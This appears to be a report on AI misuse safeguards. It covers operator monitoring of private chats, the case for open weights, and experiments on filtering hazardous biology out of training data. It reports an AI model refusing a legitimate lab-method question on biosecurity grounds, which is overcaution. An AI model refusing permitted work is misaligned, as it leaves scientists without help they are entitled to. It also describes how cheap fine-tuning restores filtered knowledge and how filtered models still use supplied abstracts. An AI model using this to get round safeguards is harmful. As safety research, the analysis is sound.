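An operator could still put a monitor inside the sealed part to block dangerous answers or direct suicidal users to a crisis line without any person seeing the text. The operator would also normally know who pays for an account and how heavily they use it. In principle the monitor could send out a flag, but anyone inspecting the published software could see this, and many users would think it broke the service's promise.

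Referrals to the police would be weakened most if an operator couldn't read users' messages. A reviewer at OpenAI read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages and could have told the police. Without that access, an operator could at most report that an automated system had flagged an account, which would be far too little to justify a visit to someone's home. The service could still keep much of the protection that comes from blocking answers, but it would have very little human judgment to rely on.

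### The case for private and open models

People have good reasons to want conversations that no company can read. They tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and thoughts of suicide, and the copyright case against OpenAI showed that a lawsuit between other parties can give lawyers access to millions of chats, though with names removed. When a provider has no log, the chats can't leak from it or reach a hostile government through it. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, finds that businesses accept a weaker model and higher running costs for this kind of control. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo's weights partly because customers want to use their own hardware and data.

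Researchers complain more specifically that overcautious monitors block legitimate work. In the test in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. All the open-weight models answered, and an expert in the technique gave the best of their reports 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5's report. The test covered only one question, but it shows how such refusals can drive legitimate scientists toward models that nobody monitors. Safety researchers also need open weights to study and modify a model's internal workings.

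Independence from a few large companies matters most to people those companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with no real commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. Mozilla also reports that US policymakers considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

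None of these benefits removes the security concern, which is about very few people who could do enormous harm. If monitors caught 80% of the attackers who used hosted models, but a quarter of all attackers ran their own models, the monitors would catch only 60% of all attackers. The share who ran their own could be higher among careful planners.

The concern is stronger for some private services than for others. Operators can still block dangerous answers under zero-retention contracts and in sealed chats, and most of the people whose data is hidden have ordinary secrets. The Māori speech model and the cassava app contain no knowledge that would help with a weapon. The case for caution is strongest for large general models that contain extensive knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and developers have to exercise that caution before they publish the weights. A ban on running K3.1 Pro at home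 would now mostly burden people who obey the law, since anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it.

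## Training a model without the dangerous facts: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Developers can try to keep hazardous facts out of a model's training data. A model that never learned a fact can't supply it from memory, so a user who needs it has to look it up, which may leave a record with a search company or a website. Filtering the training data might therefore bring back some of the warning signs of misuse that chatbots removed, even when the model runs on a private machine.

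EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, tested such filtering with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured what the filtered models knew and how easily further training could restore the missing knowledge. They did not study whether the models' users would be easier to detect.

### How the filter worked

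The researchers started with scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge. The test covers facts that are harmless in themselves but related to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. On a labeled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "immune complexes", which are common in ordinary medical writing.

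A small classifier could check each document the blocklist had flagged and keep the harmless ones. The researchers' "strong filter" skipped this step and deleted every flagged document. Their "weak filter" used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. Even using it throughout would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Labeling so much text accurately is harder, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes it as a critical challenge.

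The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each had the same design and the same amount of training text, so differences in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

### What the filtered models knew

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
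| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on the first three tests. The researchers removed many of the original biology questions because models could guess the answers without seeing the question. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know an answer, the share of answers it knows is

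k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

On the multiple-choice test, this gives 24% for the unfiltered model and 12% for the one with the weak filter. Someone who needed all the answers would have had to look up 76% of them with the unfiltered model and 88% with the filtered one. The filter removed half the hazardous knowledge but would have caused few extra lookups, because such a small model contained little of it. Large current models contain far more, so removing half would send users to a search engine much more often.

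Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. After allowing for guessing, the model kept about two-thirds of its hazardous knowledge. The team also found that a classifier can test well but filter poorly. When they added the classifier that had done best on artificial examples as a second step, the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge.

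### When the model can read the answer

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous information they had not learned if it was given to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered model scored almost at random without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was provided.

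Filtering had removed facts from the model but not its ability to understand a scientific abstract. This is a weakness in the safeguard, but it could help investigators. The researchers gave each model the right abstract, but an attacker would have to search for it, and a search company, website or AI provider could log that search.

This argument about detection is an inference from the experiment, and none of the filtering studies described here makes it. O'Brien and colleagues come closest in two footnotes. They note that if a model has to search for hazardous information, a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model probably adds little. They also suggest that providers could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let a model consult it only for trusted users. The provider would then know who had access and what they looked up, much as with restricted pathogen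 data.

Circuit breaking can make a model worse at using hazardous text. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on hazardous biology. Models with this protection did poorly even when they had the abstract, so their users would have had to understand the paper without help. But none of the models withstood further training on hazardous text combined with access to the abstracts.

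### What the extra lookups would be worth

Filtering would mostly bring back technical searches, which rarely help police find an unknown suspect. These searches would be more useful against someone police already suspected, or to corroborate concerns about a worrying purchase.

More lookups would also give investigators more chances to find a usable record. Suppose someone needs n facts, a model can supply a share k of them from memory, and each lookup has a probability r of leaving a record that police can connect to that person. If the lookups are independent, the chance of at least one such record is

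1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵏ⁾

In an invented example, a person needs 40 facts, the model knows 75% of them, and each lookup of a missing fact has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one of the 10 lookups is 40%. If filtering reduced the model's knowledge to 25% of the facts, the person would need 30 lookups, and the chance would rise to 79%. But if one file contained everything the person needed, there would be only one lookup to detect, and the chance would be 5%. The real gain from filtering would also be smaller than the example suggests, because someone who hides one lookup will probably hide the others too.

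The gain would be smaller still if an agent on a provider's servers fetched the missing facts, because the provider would already have the user's prompt. Filtering could matter more for a model on the user's own computer. If the user had to go online for the missing facts, a search company might again have a query from the user's connection. This would not happen if the user already had the relevant papers or textbooks on the computer, since the models in the open-book test needed only the text.

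Users may also fail to notice that a model lacks a fact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for dangerous material. Their filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to medical questions. A user who believed a wrong answer would have no reason to look anything up, although the mistake might also ruin their plans. A refusal would be more likely to send the user to a search engine. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models.

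### Putting the facts back

Anyone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens from hazardous-biology papers. According to EleutherAI, the filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking alone failed after a little fine-tuning, even when the text was Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology.

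The filter withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about $50. They treat that as enough fine-tuning to recover the lost performance, a less favorable view of the filter than EleutherAI's.

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Collecting it could also leave many more records than asking a few questions. But only one person would have to do this. If they shared the retrained model, anyone who downloaded it could get the facts from its memory.

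Maiwald and colleagues tested how well filtering holds up in models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. Restoring performance cost at most about $79, even for their largest model. These models don't answer factual questions, so the result shows how durable filtering is but not how many lookups it would cause. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. The low cost of reversing filtering weakens that justification when the missing data are easy to obtain.

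Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, then used some of it during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. A model with about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model originally.

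### Whether larger models fill the gaps

A more capable model might work out a missing fact from the biology it still knows. Experiments so far are somewhat reassuring, because filtering causes a larger loss in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this both when they removed individual medical words and phrases and when they removed whole documents. With words and phrases removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

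In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues also found it in protein models.

Filtered models still improved with size, even as the gap widened. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a correlation measure of how well they predicted the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones, which were trained without viral proteins. The larger filtered models could apply some of what they had learned from other proteins.

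If the filtered model can answer a question, the user has no need to search, even if an unfiltered model would have given a better answer. Detection therefore depends more on whether the filtered model can answer than on the gap between the two models. The largest model in these experiments had less than 1/200 as many parameters as Amazon's Ergo. The scaling tests mostly measured how well models predict text or proteins, so they provide little evidence about whether a much larger model could work out a missing step by reasoning.

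### Filtering in released models

OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, according to its model card, quoted in Fortune (2025). Yet the model later beat the expert reference on human pathogens in Reflection's tests without looking anything up. Some of the test questions may concern ordinary microbiology that OpenAI never meant to remove. Still, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence that users will have to search for hazardous information.

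Outsiders can rarely check how thorough a filter was. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training. These companies could publish hazardous-knowledge scores for matched models trained with and without the filter, as Chen and colleagues did, and still keep the dangerous text private.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument", because a developer that wants versions of a model with and without advanced virology has to train two models. Roland and colleagues worked with Anthropic to develop a method that stores virology in a separate part of the network, which a provider can remove for most users and keep for an approved laboratory. The provider would then know which customers had access to that part.

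In tests, removing that part worked about as well as filtering, but Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. The company also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

Even if every developer filtered its next model thoroughly, people could keep using the unfiltered models they had already downloaded. Established facts about known pathogens change slowly, so an old model could keep supplying those facts for years without a search.
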